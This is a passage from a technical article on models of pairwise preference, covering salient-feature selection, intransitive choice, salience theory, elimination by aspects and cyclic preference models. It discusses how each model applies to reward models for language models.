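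The weights are identifiable if no two sets of weights give the same probabilities for every pair. Bower and Balzano prove that this holds exactly when the lists x for all the pairs span all d dimensions. If they don't, some nonzero vector v satisfies v·x = 0 for every pair, and adding v to the weights changes no prediction. The simplest way this can happen is that the rule never selects one of the features.

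Selection can also make weights identifiable when they otherwise would not be. In the worked example, each item's features add up to 3. Adding the same amount to every weight therefore raises all three full-feature utilities equally, which leaves the all-feature model's predictions unchanged. Top-1 selection isolates one feature in each pair, so the comparisons determine all three weights.

The condition can fail in practice. When Bower and Balzano fitted the model to judgments of legislative districts, the rule selected only 25 of the 27 features across the training pairs. The data therefore contained no information about the other two weights, and the penalty on large weights would have set both to zero, leaving those features out of a ranking meant to use all 27.

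### How many comparisons it takes

Bower and Balzano's main theorem limits the error in the estimated weights ŵ. It assumes that the researcher draws pairs uniformly at random and that the answers are independent. Once the number of comparisons m passes a threshold, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖ŵ − w‖ = O( (exp(b)/λ) · √((β²d + β√d) log(4d/δ) / m) ).

Here b is the largest absolute log odds for any pair, and β is the largest selected gap on any feature. λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of xxᵀ over all pairs. It measures how much information the comparisons provide about the combination of weights they constrain least, and it is positive exactly when the weights are identifiable.

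Because of the square root, halving the error limit takes four times as many comparisons. The factor exp(b) appears because lopsided pairs are hard to learn from. Win rates of 99% and 99.5% look much the same in a sample, but their log odds are 4.6 and 5.3. The theorem also restricts the fit to weights that keep every log odds within b. Without this restriction, a small sample in which one side always wins can push a weight towards infinity.

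If people use only one feature per pair, a corollary shows that the number of comparisons that guarantees a given error depends on the feature that decides the fewest pairs. If price decides only 1% of pairs, then only about 1% of comparisons give any information about the weight on price. Even in the best case, where each of the d features decides an equal share of the pairs, the number grows like d² log(d/δ). If λ and the other quantities in the theorem stayed constant as d grew, d log(d/δ) would be enough, which is smaller by a factor of ten when there are ten features.

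Another corollary gives the number of comparisons needed to put every pair in the right order, which grows as 1/α², where α is the smallest gap between any two full-feature utilities. In the worked example, B and C are 0.1 apart, and the next smallest gap is 0.4. Tolerating one pair in the wrong order therefore cuts the number needed by a factor of 16.

These guarantees are far too conservative for planning a study. With the constants from Bower and Balzano's supplement, they require about 140 million comparisons to be 95% sure of the full ranking in the worked example. The standard large-sample approximation for logistic regression gives about 12,000. That is still a lot for three items, and this estimate assumes that the researcher knows exactly which feature people use for each pair.

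### Simulated choices

Bower and Balzano first used simulations to see how often the model violates transitivity. They drew a set of weights and 100 items with 10 features each from normal distributions. They calculated the exact choice probability for every pair, with t from 1 to 10, and repeated this with ten fresh draws. For triads in which A beats B and B beats C, they measured how often each grade of stochastic transitivity failed. They also counted the pairs whose direct comparison contradicted the true ranking.

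The simulations produced both intransitive choices and pairwise inconsistencies. Violations of transitivity became rarer as t increased, and the all-feature model (t = 10) produced no violations of any kind. Bower and Balzano plot the other rates without giving the values, but report that the rates barely varied between draws. They calculated the probabilities exactly, so sampling noise cannot explain the violations.

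However, the rates depend on the simulation's design. The simulated features are independent, so an item that is ahead on one feature is often behind on another. In real data, good qualities often go together. When most of the gaps in a pair favour the same item, ignoring some of them is less likely to change the winner.

Bower and Balzano also simulated choices made with top-1 selection and fitted them in two ways, once with the correct rule and once with all the features. With the correct rule, the error in the weights kept falling as the number of comparisons rose from 100 to 51,200, at almost the same rate as the theoretical limit. They report slopes of −0.154 for the measured error and −0.151 for the limit. These match the square-root law if the error is in powers of ten and the number of comparisons in powers of two, in which case each doubling of the data cuts the error by about 30%.

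The all-feature model did not improve with more data. It assumes that all ten features affect every choice, when only one does, so more comparisons only bring it closer to the wrong weights. Some of this error probably doesn't affect the ranking, because shrinking every weight by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged. Every simulated feature has the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be selected, and the model should underestimate all the weights to a roughly similar degree. Real features differ in how often they stand out, so with real data the model could also get the relative sizes of the weights wrong.

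With the correct rule, the estimated weights also ranked 100 new items well and predicted unseen comparisons better than the all-feature weights did. Bower and Balzano say the better predictions are to be expected, since the salient-feature model generated the data.

The supplement's tests with the wrong t are more informative, because nobody knows the right t for real people. When people truly used one feature, the error was very sensitive to the t assumed in the fit, and assuming two features was the next best choice only with more than about a thousand comparisons. When people used three features, the choice mattered less, and assuming two or four gave roughly equal errors. Assuming one gave the worst results, worse even than ignoring salience and using all ten features.

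### What the model takes for granted

The most demanding assumption is that the researcher knows the selection function, because assuming a different one can change the recovered ranking. In the worked example, we recovered the ranking A, C, B by assuming top-1 selection. Suppose instead that people use two features per pair, and that we break the ties so that they compare A and B on features 1 and 3, B and C on features 1 and 2, and C and A on features 2 and 3. Weights of about 2.17, 2.09 and 1.94 then reproduce the same three probabilities exactly, but the full-feature utilities are now 6.43 for A, 6.11 for B and 6.06 for C, which gives the ranking A, B, C.

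More data can help expose a wrong selection function, which will usually predict new choices less well when there are many more pairs than weights. Bower and Balzano rely on this when they choose t by testing each value on data kept out of the fit. But their test only compares versions of one rule. If the researcher could pick the features separately for each pair, the model could explain almost any result. Whenever each item is better than the other on at least one feature that matters, the researcher could select features that make either one the predicted winner. The only result the model could not explain is a majority for an item that is worse on every feature.

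The model also either counts a feature fully or ignores it. In the worked example, A beats B with probability 0.917 because people look only at feature 1. If we raise B's third feature from 1 to 1.99, the prediction doesn't change. At 2.01, feature 3 has the largest gap and A's chance drops to 0.14. Real attention is unlikely to switch so abruptly. *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (2020) describes a model in which the feature weights change gradually with the set of options. In its restaurant example, people care more about the wine selection when the options are expensive, and more about fast service when they are cheap.

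The salient-feature model uses the same weights for everyone, so fitting it can attribute to salience a cycle that comes from disagreement between annotators. If all three weights in the worked example were about 0.35, the model would predict that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. Annotators with different rankings can produce the same majorities through Condorcet's paradox, even if they all consider every feature in every comparison.

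Finally, pairwise choices cannot show that full-feature utility is people's true standard. Take items X = (3, 0, 0) and Y = (0, 2, 2), with all weights equal to 1. Under top-1 selection, people choose X 95% of the time. But the full-feature utilities are 3 for X and 4 for Y, so under the model the same people would put Y first if they considered every feature. A rival theory could hold that people care only about the most striking difference, which makes X better by their own standard. Both theories give the same probability for every pairwise choice, so pairwise data cannot favour either. Bower and Balzano note that other researchers define the true ranking by each item's chance of beating a random opponent, which can give a different order.

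Evidence about the true standard has to come from outside the pairwise comparisons, for example from people who rank a longer list. Bower and Balzano use such rankings to test the model on districts, but even these rankings might not reflect every feature. Their supplement extends the model to longer lists by letting the selection function choose one set of features for the whole list. Under this extension, people who rank 20 districts could use the same few features throughout. Their ranking would contain no cycles, but it might not match a ranking based on all the features.

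### One score from cyclic choices

The model is attractive for reward learning because it can turn cyclic choices into one transitive score. A salient-feature reward model would use the usual logistic loss, but during training it would compare each pair of responses only on the features selected for that pair. After training, it would score each response on all features. Bower and Balzano do not test this use, and their real data concern districts and shoes.

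Such a reward model would, by design, contradict some of its training data. In the worked example, it would score A above C, although people chose C 86% of the time. This is an improvement if people chose C because they overlooked something they care about. But if their choices reflected their preferences, the reward model would train the AI system to produce responses that people like less.

The method would also keep any bias in the weights. Suppose labellers prefer longer answers and judge mainly by length whenever two answers differ greatly in length. The fitted model would then give length a positive weight and count it in every score. It would restore accuracy and clarity to comparisons where labellers had neglected them because of length, but it would not correct the preference for length.

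The salient-feature model is hard to apply to text because text doesn't come with a list of features. A developer could use the dimensions of a neural network's embedding, but the top-t rule depends on how the embedding's axes are oriented. If two responses differ by 2 on one axis and 0 on another, rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns this into a difference of 1.41 on each. A score that uses all the features can compensate for the rotation by adjusting its weights, but top-1 selection now discards half of what was a single difference. Bower and Balzano say they would like to learn the selection function and the features together, which might solve this problem. But the guarantee of convexity would then no longer apply, because the selection would be part of the fitting.

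Another option is to ask people about the features directly. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) breaks a preference between two objects into preferences about their features, on the hypothesis that this makes reward modelling more effective. If labellers also reported which features decided each choice, developers would have some evidence about the selection function rather than having to assume it. This works only if people's preferences are built from features. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* gives the example of someone who prefers a football to a basketball but doesn't otherwise care about a ball's bounciness, colour or size.

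## Other models in which attention or feature weights change from pair to pair

The salient-feature model is one of several theories in which a feature can count for more in some comparisons than in others. Some of these theories allow preference cycles even when people consider every feature. In others, attention keeps shifting but the majority choices still form a ranking. A feature model generally produces cycles only if the relative weights of the features depend on which two items people are comparing.

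### Thresholds and uneven differences

*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes an employer who cares most about intelligence but doesn't trust small differences in test scores. When two applicants have similar scores, the employer picks the more experienced one. Suppose applicants X, Y and Z score 2, 3 and 4 for intelligence and 6, 4 and 2 for experience, and the employer ignores intelligence gaps of 1 or less. The employer then prefers X to Y and Y to Z because of experience, but Z to X because of intelligence.

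Tversky calls this rule a lexicographic semiorder. The threshold causes cycles because two differences that are each too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. In Tversky's example, a car buyer starts with a basic model at $2,089 and adds accessories one at a time, since each seems worth its small extra cost. When the price reaches $2,593, the buyer would rather have the basic model. A lexicographic semiorder can produce a cycle with only two features, whereas top-t selection needs three.

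In a lexicographic semiorder, only one feature decides each choice, which is probably too crude to describe most people. Birnbaum (2010) tested whether two changes that were each too small to reverse a preference could reverse it together. This can't happen under a lexicographic semiorder, but four studies found that most people do combine features this way.

Tversky's more general additive-difference model lets every feature affect the choice. For each feature k, people take the difference δₖ between the two items' subjective values and apply an increasing function φₖ to it, with φₖ(−δ) = −φₖ(δ). They choose the first item if the sum of φₖ(δₖ) is positive. If every φₖ is linear, this is the ordinary weighted score. If φₖ is close to zero for small differences and then jumps, the model approaches a lexicographic semiorder.

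We can apply this to the three items from the previous section, A = (2, 1, 0), B = (0, 2, 1) and C = (1, 0, 2), with weights of 1.2, 1 and 0.9. The table gives the weighted sums when each gap keeps its sign and counts in proportion to its size, its square or its square root.

| How a gap counts | A over B | B over C | C over A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its size | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.4 | Ranking A, C, B |
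| Its square | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A |
| Its square root | −0.20 | −0.69 | −0.93 | B beats A, C beats B, A beats C |

Here, people use all three features in every comparison, so a cycle doesn't show that they overlooked any. The cycle's direction is still informative because it depends on how much influence large gaps have. Squaring the gaps gives large ones extra influence and produces the same cycle as top-1 selection. Taking their square roots favours the item with several small advantages, which reverses the cycle.

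Tversky proves that with three or more features, the additive-difference model is transitive for all possible items only if every φₖ is a straight line. With two features, the functions may curve, but they must have the same shape up to a change of units. Even when the functions curve, a small set of items can be free of cycles, so an experiment that finds no cycles doesn't refute the model.

Tversky also expected people to be more likely to score each option separately when they see one complete option after another, and more likely to compare differences when they see the options feature by feature. Comparing differences makes cycles possible.

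### Salience theory

Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer introduced salience theory in 2012 to explain choices between gambles. It treats each possible state of the world much like a feature, and people give more weight to states in which the two payoffs contrast sharply. A salience function measures the contrast. For positive payoffs x and y, a standard choice is

|x − y| / (x + y + θ),

where θ is a small positive constant. Salience increases when the gap widens at both ends, but it falls when both payoffs rise by the same amount. A $10 gap is therefore more salient between $10 and $20 than between $110 and $120. Top-t selection treats these two gaps as equal.

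Consider three gambles on a wheel with three equal sectors:

| Gamble | Sector 1 | Sector 2 | Sector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $30 | $20 | $10 |
| B | $10 | $30 | $20 |
| C | $20 | $10 | $30 |

Each gamble pays $10, $20 or $30 with equal probability, so any theory that scores a gamble only by its own payoffs and probabilities gives all three the same value. But A is $20 better than B in sector 1 and $10 worse in the other two. With θ close to zero, the saliences are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.33. Multiplying each gap by its salience gives A an advantage of 10 and B an advantage of 5.3, so the model predicts that people choose A. The same three pairs of payoffs appear in the other two comparisons, so it also predicts that they choose B over C and C over A.

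This cycle doesn't depend on the exact formula. The $20 gap equals the two $10 gaps combined, so it outweighs them whenever the $30–$10 contrast gets more weight than either of the smaller contrasts. If every state had the same weight regardless of contrast, the theory would reduce to expected value (or expected utility) and the cycle would disappear.

Regret theory leads to similar predictions from a different psychological starting point. In regret theory, people compare what they receive in each state with what the other gamble would have paid, and they try to avoid large disappointments. In its general form, they choose A over B when

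Σ pₛ Q(aₛ, bₛ) > 0,

where pₛ is the probability of state s, aₛ and bₛ are the payoffs, and Q changes sign when the payoffs swap places. If the weight on a state increases smoothly with its salience, salience theory has this form too, with Q equal to the weight times the payoff gap. Herweg and Müller have examined this relationship in detail. Where the two theories share the same Q, choices between pairs of gambles cannot show whether attention or regret is responsible.

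### Elimination by aspects

Tversky (1972), in *Choice by elimination*, proposed a model that uses features but cannot produce cycles. Each item has a set of aspects, such as "has a garden" or "near a station" for a house, and each aspect has a positive weight. People pick an aspect at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and eliminate every option that lacks it. They repeat this until one option remains. Aspects that both items share cannot decide a choice between them, so

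P(A over B) = a / (a + b),

where a is the total weight of the aspects that only A has, and b is the total weight of those that only B has.

In elimination by aspects, attention changes at random from choice to choice, but the chance of picking the aspects in a given order doesn't depend on the pair. We can therefore imagine that people draw a complete order of the aspects before they see the items. Each order ranks all the items, with ties only between items that have the same aspects. This makes the model a mixture of rankings, so it obeys the triangle inequality. *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects* (Kohli and Jedidi, 2015) derives it as a random-utility model by giving the aspects independent random utilities with extreme-value distributions.

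Elimination by aspects also satisfies moderate stochastic transitivity, which rules out majority cycles. Let u(A) be the total weight of A's aspects, and let d(A, B) = a + b be the total weight of the aspects on which A and B differ. The formula then becomes

P(A over B) = 1/2 + (u(A) − u(B)) / (2d(A, B)).

Any aspect that separates A from C must also separate A from B or B from C, so d(A, C) is at most d(A, B) + d(B, C). If A beats B and B beats C, the ratio of utility gap to distance for A and C is at least a weighted average of the ratios for the other two pairs. It is therefore no lower than the smaller of those two ratios, as moderate stochastic transitivity requires.

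Strong stochastic transitivity can fail in the model. Suppose a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome each have one aspect with a weight of 1, and a small cash bonus has a weight of 0.01. Everyone prefers Paris with the bonus to Paris without it, and people choose Paris without it over Rome half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires everyone to prefer Paris with the bonus to Rome, but the model predicts that people will choose it only 50.2% of the time (1.01/2.01).

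### Pairs that are hard to compare

He and Natenzon (2023) use the term "moderate utility models" for models in which choice probabilities depend on the utility gap between two items divided by the distance between them. Elimination by aspects is one such model, and *Moderate Utility* shows that nested logit and the version of Thurstone's model with correlated noise are too.

An experiment by Tversky and Russo shows why the distance matters. Prison inmates in Michigan judged which of two rectangles had the larger area. When the rectangles had similar shapes, the inmates picked the larger one 85% of the time. When the same larger rectangle was paired with one of a more different shape, they picked it only 67% of the time, although the smaller rectangle had the same area as before. When the two smaller rectangles were paired with each other, each was chosen half the time. These results violate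 the strong grade but satisfy the moderate one.

Moderate utility still makes testable predictions. Suppose we know the majority ranking of a set of items, and no two choice probabilities are equal. According to He and Natenzon, the moderate grade rules out a third of the possible orders of those probabilities for three items, more than three quarters for four items and more than 94% for five.

He and Natenzon also prove that neither the class of moderate utility models nor the class of random-utility models contains the other. The choices of Jim's adviser fit a mixture of rankings but contain a cycle, so no moderate utility model can describe them. Choices that fit a moderate utility model but no mixture of rankings require at least six items, because with five or fewer, any choices that satisfy the moderate grade also fit a mixture of rankings.

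Shubatt and Yang's model of comparison complexity uses features to calculate the distance. It divides the difference in weighted scores by the sum of the absolute weighted gaps. If one item is at least as good on every feature and better on some, this ratio is 1 and the choice is as easy as possible. For A and B in the worked example, the weighted gaps are 2.4, −1 and −0.9, so the ratio is 0.5/4.3, or about 0.12. The trade-offs make the comparison difficult, but dividing by a positive number cannot change the winner, so the majorities still rank the items A, C, B.

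In a later paper on items with several features, He and Natenzon (2024) give conditions under which choice data separately reveal how much better one item is (vertical differentiation) and how different the items are in other ways (horizontal differentiation). The distinction matters for reward models because a choice rate near 50% can mean either that two responses are about equally good or that they are too different to compare easily.

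### Weights that depend on the average option

The linear context logit, from *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, lets the features of the options change the weights directly. For a pair of items with feature lists xᵢ and xⱼ, the log odds of choosing i are

(θ + Mx̄) · (xᵢ − xⱼ).

Here θ contains the base weights, x̄ is the average of the two feature lists, and M is a table of context effects. Each entry of M is the amount by which a higher average on one feature changes the weight on another. Unlike the selection function in the salient-feature model, M is learned from the data, and the loss is still convex. But the model needs d² + d parameters for d features, which is 756 for a data set with 27 features.

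The restaurant example that accompanies the model comes close to a cycle. Price, service speed and wine have base weights of −1, 1 and 1. Each extra unit of average price adds 1 to the weight on wine and takes 1 from the weight on speed. In that order, the features are (−1, 1, −2) for Quick Taco, (1, 0, 1) for Steak Deluxe and (1, −3, 2) for Château Caviar. Quick Taco beats Château Caviar with probability 88%, and Château Caviar beats Steak Deluxe with probability 88%, but Quick Taco and Steak Deluxe tie. If we raise Steak Deluxe's wine score to 1.5, we get a cycle:

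- Quick Taco beats Château Caviar 88% of the time, because the latter's service is very slow.
- Château Caviar beats Steak Deluxe 73% of the time, because both are expensive and people mainly care about the wine.
- Steak Deluxe beats Quick Taco 62% of the time, because its wine is much better and its service is only slightly slower.

The three probabilities sum to 2.23, so no mixture of rankings can produce them. *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects* describes the model as compatible with random utility, but this holds only within a single set of options, because the utilities change when the options do.

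Context effects don't always produce cycles. Suppose M is symmetric, so that price changes the weight on wine as much as wine changes the weight on price. When we multiply out the formula, the terms that involve both items cancel, and each item has the score θ·x + ½x·Mx. This is a Bradley-Terry model whose features include squares and products of the original ones. Only the asymmetric part of M can create a nonzero cycle sum.

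It is also hard to turn a fitted linear context logit into a single reward, because the base weights θ depend on where we put the zero of each scale. With zero at the average price, as above, the base weights rank the restaurants Steak Deluxe, Quick Taco, Château Caviar. If we move the zero to the price of the expensive restaurants, the base weights become −1, 0 and 2, and the ranking becomes Château Caviar, Steak Deluxe, Quick Taco. The pairwise predictions don't change. To use the base weights as the reward, a developer would have to decide which context should count as the standard one.

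### Rational choices from noisy comparisons

In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues assume that people have stable utilities but cannot calculate them exactly. They aim to explain context effects, where a new option changes the choice between two existing ones. For example, a trip to London with free coffee may become more popular when people also see the same trip without coffee.

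Their model builds on earlier work by Howes and colleagues and assumes people have two sources of evidence. The first is a noisy estimate of each option's total utility. The second is a feature-by-feature comparison of whether one option is higher, lower or about equal. These comparisons are sometimes wrong, and each feature has a tolerance within which two values count as equal. In the model, people combine both sources according to the rules of probability and choose the option with the highest expected utility.

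The calculation is too slow for ordinary preference learning, so De Peuter and colleagues train two neural networks to approximate it. One predicts the expected utilities from the noisy evidence, and the other predicts how often people will choose each option, given their weights and noise levels. The result is the Computationally Rational Choice Surrogate (CRCS).

The underlying model can produce cycles in pairwise choices. Suppose, for items A, B and C again, that the estimates of total utility are so noisy that people rely almost entirely on the feature comparisons. If those comparisons are accurate and people expect all the features to vary equally, each win counts in proportion to the feature's weight. A beats B on one feature, with a weight of 1.2, but B beats A on two, with a total weight of 1.9, so people choose B. For the same reason, they choose C over B and A over C.

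This cycle runs in the opposite direction to the one from top-1 selection. People who notice only the largest gap choose A over B, while people who know which item is better on each feature, but not by how much, choose B over A. Yet the second group is making the best use of limited information, and if they could calculate the utilities exactly, they would rank the items A, C, B.

CRCS cannot represent one feature changing the weight of another, as price changes the weight of wine in the restaurant example. De Peuter and colleagues therefore combine it with the linear context logit by replacing its fixed weights w with w + Mx̄. The combination predicted choices better than CRCS alone on two of their four data sets, equally well on one and worse on one.

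### Attention as a multiplier

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, applies limited attention directly to reward models. Each response has a deliberative reward R, which is how highly people would rate it after considering everything relevant. The log odds of choosing response i over response j are

ηᵢⱼ + βᵢⱼ(Rᵢ − Rⱼ).

The attention multiplier β is never negative and can differ from pair to pair. The default η covers influences that don't depend on the reward gap, such as the order of the responses or a striking format. Xing motivates the formula with the theory of rational inattention, in which people gather information only when it is worth the effort, but doesn't strictly derive the formula from that theory.

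People might split evenly between two responses because the responses are almost equally good, or because one is much better in a way that is hard to notice. The formula separates these cases, while Bradley-Terry treats both as a small reward gap.

Uneven attention can make a Bradley-Terry model produce the wrong ranking even if the majority is right about every pair. In Xing's example, A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. The table shows one version of this example, along with the best Bradley-Terry fit when each pair is compared equally often.

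| Pair | Reward gap | Attention | Log odds | People choose the first | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

The fitted scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the model ranks B above A. The scores follow the average win rates, which are 60% for A and 64% for B. B's rate is higher because it easily beats C. Perhaps B and C are similar short answers and C contains an obvious mistake, while A is a long answer that is hard to compare with either.

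Collecting more labels for these pairs would not correct the ranking. The reversal doesn't prove that attention is limited, since disagreement between people had the same effect in the population with rankings ABC, BCA and ACB. The reversal also doesn't require especially erratic attention. If people chose A over C slightly more often, say 60.5% of the time, the probabilities would satisfy the moderate grade, so a moderate utility model could produce them, but Bradley-Terry would still put B first.

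Without defaults, Xing's model cannot produce a preference cycle. Multiplying a reward gap by a positive number doesn't change its sign, so the majority always favours the response with the higher reward. If attention is zero, people split evenly. The model can still break the triangle inequality and reproduce the choices of Bob's adviser.

Defaults make cycles possible, and even a consistent bias is enough if attention varies. Suppose A is the best response and C the worst, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 as before, but people are also drawn to longer answers. B is longer than A and C is longer still, so the default favours B over A by 1, C over B by 1 and C over A by 2. If attention is 2 for the first two pairs and 0.5 for A and C, the log odds are:

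- A over B: −1 + 2 × 1 = 1
- B over C: −1 + 2 × 1 = 1
- C over A: 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1

Each response beats the next 73% of the time, and the probabilities sum to 2.19. If attention were the same for every pair, the length bias could still distort the ranking, but it could not create a cycle, because each response would have a single score that combined its reward with its length.

Xing finds signs of varying feature weights and of attention effects in a perceptual experiment where 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The effect of a given difference in angle on the log odds varied sixfold between people. Looking at one bar for an extra second was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it, about the same as the effect of one full step in accuracy. However, people may look longer at a bar because they are already inclined to choose it, and judging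 angles is much simpler than judging two pieces of text.

Low attention also makes labels less informative. Xing shows that when the signal is weak, the minimum number of labels needed to tell which of two responses is better grows as 1/β², so halving attention roughly quadruples that number.

### Context that belongs to the item

Feature weights can depend on context without producing inconsistency. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) studies how to teach robots preferences that apply in different situations. A robot should keep its arm away from a hot stove, but the distance doesn't matter when the stove is off. The person's preference for safety is the same in both cases, and only the importance of the distance changes.

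Their method learns a calibrated feature for each original one. The calibrated version of "distance from the stove" takes the distance and the rest of the scene as input. When the stove is off, this feature should have the same value at every distance. A separate set of weights represents how much the person cares about the stove, the laptop and so on. To learn the calibrated features, the robot shows people two scenes and asks which one better respects one feature, such as keeping a safe distance from the stove. It learns the weights from ordinary questions about which scene people prefer.

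In simulations, after an initial round of questions about the features, this method needed about a tenth as many preference questions as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also tested the feature questions on 12 people, who taught a robot how the sharpness of a utensil and the heat of a stove should affect its distance from a person and from the stove. Each participant answered 100 questions per feature, then rated unlabelled models trained on the first 25, the first 50 or all 100 answers, along with the original feature. They rated every trained model significantly higher than the original feature. Ratings improved between 25 and 50 answers and then levelled off.

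This approach cannot represent cycles because the context is part of each scene. The stove in a scene is hot or cold no matter what people compare that scene with, so each scene has one score. The same applies to a reward model that scores a response given its prompt. It can favor short responses for one prompt and detailed ones for another, but its scores for the responses to any single prompt still form a ranking.

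The participants also disagreed about how context should matter. Only six of the 12 shared a general preference about the robot's distance from a person, and only seven about its distance from the stove. Pooling their answers could therefore still produce a Condorcet cycle.

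## Models that represent cycles without named features

A developer who trains a reward model wants to predict which response people will choose, and may not need to know why. Text also has no ready-made list of features. Some researchers therefore use models that learn a few numbers for each item directly from the comparisons and can represent cycles. These models can fit a cycle whether it comes from shifting attention, disagreement between people or something else.

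### Blades and chests

The blade-chest model, which Chen and Joachims published in 2016, treats a comparison as a match between two players. Each player has two learned vectors, a "blade" for attack and a "chest" for defence. Player a tends to win when a's blade is close to b's chest and b's blade is far from a's chest. The log odds of a beating b are

|b_blade − a_chest|² − |a_blade − b_chest|² + γ(a) − γ(b),

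where γ is an ordinary score for each player. If all the blades and chests are zero, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Another version uses products instead of distances:

a_blade · b_chest − b_blade · a_chest + γ(a) − γ(b).

Multiplying out the squares shows that the distance version is twice the product part plus a difference between two scores, which γ can absorb. The two versions can therefore represent the same choice probabilities.

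Makhijani and Ugander report that the model improves only modestly on Bradley-Terry when the vectors have a few dimensions, but performs well when they have roughly as many dimensions as there are items. The number of parameters then grows with the square of the number of items, as it would if we stored a separate probability for every pair.

### Why cycles make fitting harder

Makhijani and Ugander also prove a theorem about any model that gives each item its own vector and uses a fixed function f to turn two vectors into a choice probability. If log f is concave, the fitting problem is convex and therefore easy to solve, but the model cannot produce a cycle.

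If log f is concave, the model cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each item appears once in first place and once in second place across the pairs (A, B), (B, C) and (C, A), so the average pair is (m, m), where m is the average of the three items' vectors. Concavity implies that f(m, m) is at least the geometric mean of the three probabilities, which is above one half. But f(m, m) must be exactly one half, because an item must beat an identical item half the time.

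The theorem does not apply to the salient-feature model or the linear context logit because their features are known in advance and their unknowns are weights that all the items share. If the features also have to be learned, the estimation problem is no longer convex.

*Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2025) keeps the fitting problem convex by giving up the item vectors. It treats the whole table of pairwise probabilities as the unknown and assumes that the table is approximately low-rank. However, the table covers only the items in the data, so it cannot score a new response. The theorem also matters less for reward models than for small data sets, because fitting a neural network is non-convex even when the network gives each response a single score.

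### Taking a majority of attributes

Makhijani and Ugander propose a majority-vote model. Each item has an odd number of learned attributes, and every comparison adds fresh noise to each attribute. The item that scores higher on more attributes wins. Three attributes are enough to produce cycles of any length and strength, and to match any pairwise win probabilities among three items.

Suppose the learned attributes are A = (2, 1, 0), B = (0, 2, 1) and C = (1, 0, 2). B is ahead of A on two of the three attributes, C is ahead of B on two, and A is ahead of C on two. With logistic noise in each attribute gap, B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, each 58% of the time. Multiplying all the attributes by five raises each probability to 98.7%. Their sum is then 2.96, far above the limit of 2 for a mixture of rankings.

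A mixture uses the preference of one randomly chosen voter, while this model uses the majority preference of a committee. Suppose the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB each belong to a third of annotators. One random annotator prefers A to B 67% of the time, but the majority of three random annotators does so 74% of the time. The same holds for B over C and C over A, so the three majority probabilities sum to 2.22. A data set that stores only majority labels can therefore break the triangle inequality even if every annotator has a consistent ranking.

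### A vector for each response

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the vector approach to language models. The main alternative is a network that reads both responses together and predicts the winner. This network can represent cycles, but the number of runs it needs grows with the square of the number of responses, and its prediction can depend on which response comes first. The paper's general preference model reads each response once, along with the prompt, and produces a vector.

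In two dimensions, response i has a vector (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the log odds of choosing i over j are

xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ.

This formula is skew-symmetric, meaning swapping i and j reverses its sign. It equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the anticlockwise angle from i to j, so a response beats any other that lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. With more dimensions, the model sums this quantity over several planes.

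To make a cycle, we can place three vectors of length 1 at equal angles, with A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.866) and C = (−0.5, −0.866). The log odds are:

- A over B: 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866
- B over C: (−0.5) × (−0.866) − 0.866 × (−0.5) = 0.866
- C over A: (−0.5) × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866

Each response beats the next 70% of the time. The probabilities sum to 2.11, so no mixture of rankings can produce this cycle. Doubling the length of the vectors raises each probability to 97%.

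Bradley-Terry is the special case where every vector has the same second coordinate. If that coordinate is 1, the log odds are xᵢ − xⱼ. In two dimensions, three responses form a cycle only when the triangle formed by the tips of their vectors contains the origin. If all the vectors lie within a 180° arc, the majority preferences follow a ranking, but the probabilities may not fit Bradley-Terry. For example, vectors of length 1 at 0°, 60° and 150° make A beat B 70% of the time, B beat C 73% of the time and A beat C 62% of the time. These probabilities violate moderate stochastic transitivity even though there is no cycle.

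With two-dimensional vectors, the general preference model can match any three pairwise probabilities on a triad. The cycle from top-1 selection had log odds of 2.4, 2.0 and 1.8, and the vectors A = (1, 0), B = (0, 2.4) and C = (−0.83, −1.8) reproduce it. Bower and Balzano's model also recovered the ranking A, C, B from those choices, using known features and an assumed selection function. The general preference model does not represent an underlying ranking of this kind.

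Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough dimensions, the model can reproduce any table of log odds. A perfect fit at that size is no evidence for the model, because it would fit anything. The two-dimensional version does make a testable prediction about four items, which plays the same role as Bradley-Terry's zero cycle sum:

L(A, B)L(C, D) − L(A, C)L(B, D) + L(A, D)L(B, C) = 0,

where L is the log odds of choosing the first item over the second.

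### Adding a reward to the vectors

The two-dimensional model can represent a cycle among three responses or a fourth response that beats all three, but not both. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle in that order, and D beats all three. All three terms on the left-hand side of the equation are then negative, so they cannot add up to zero.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this geometrically and shows that four dimensions are enough, since one plane can hold the cycle and another can hold D's advantage. The paper also claims that for any fixed number of dimensions, some cycle rules out a dominant response. But the proof fixes the cycle's vectors in advance and shows only that no further vector can beat them all. A fitted model could represent the same cycle with different vectors, and the paper's own four-dimensional construction works for a cycle of any length.

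Their remedy is the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, which adds a scalar reward r to the general preference model. The log odds of choosing i over j are

r(i) − r(j) + vᵢ · Wvⱼ,

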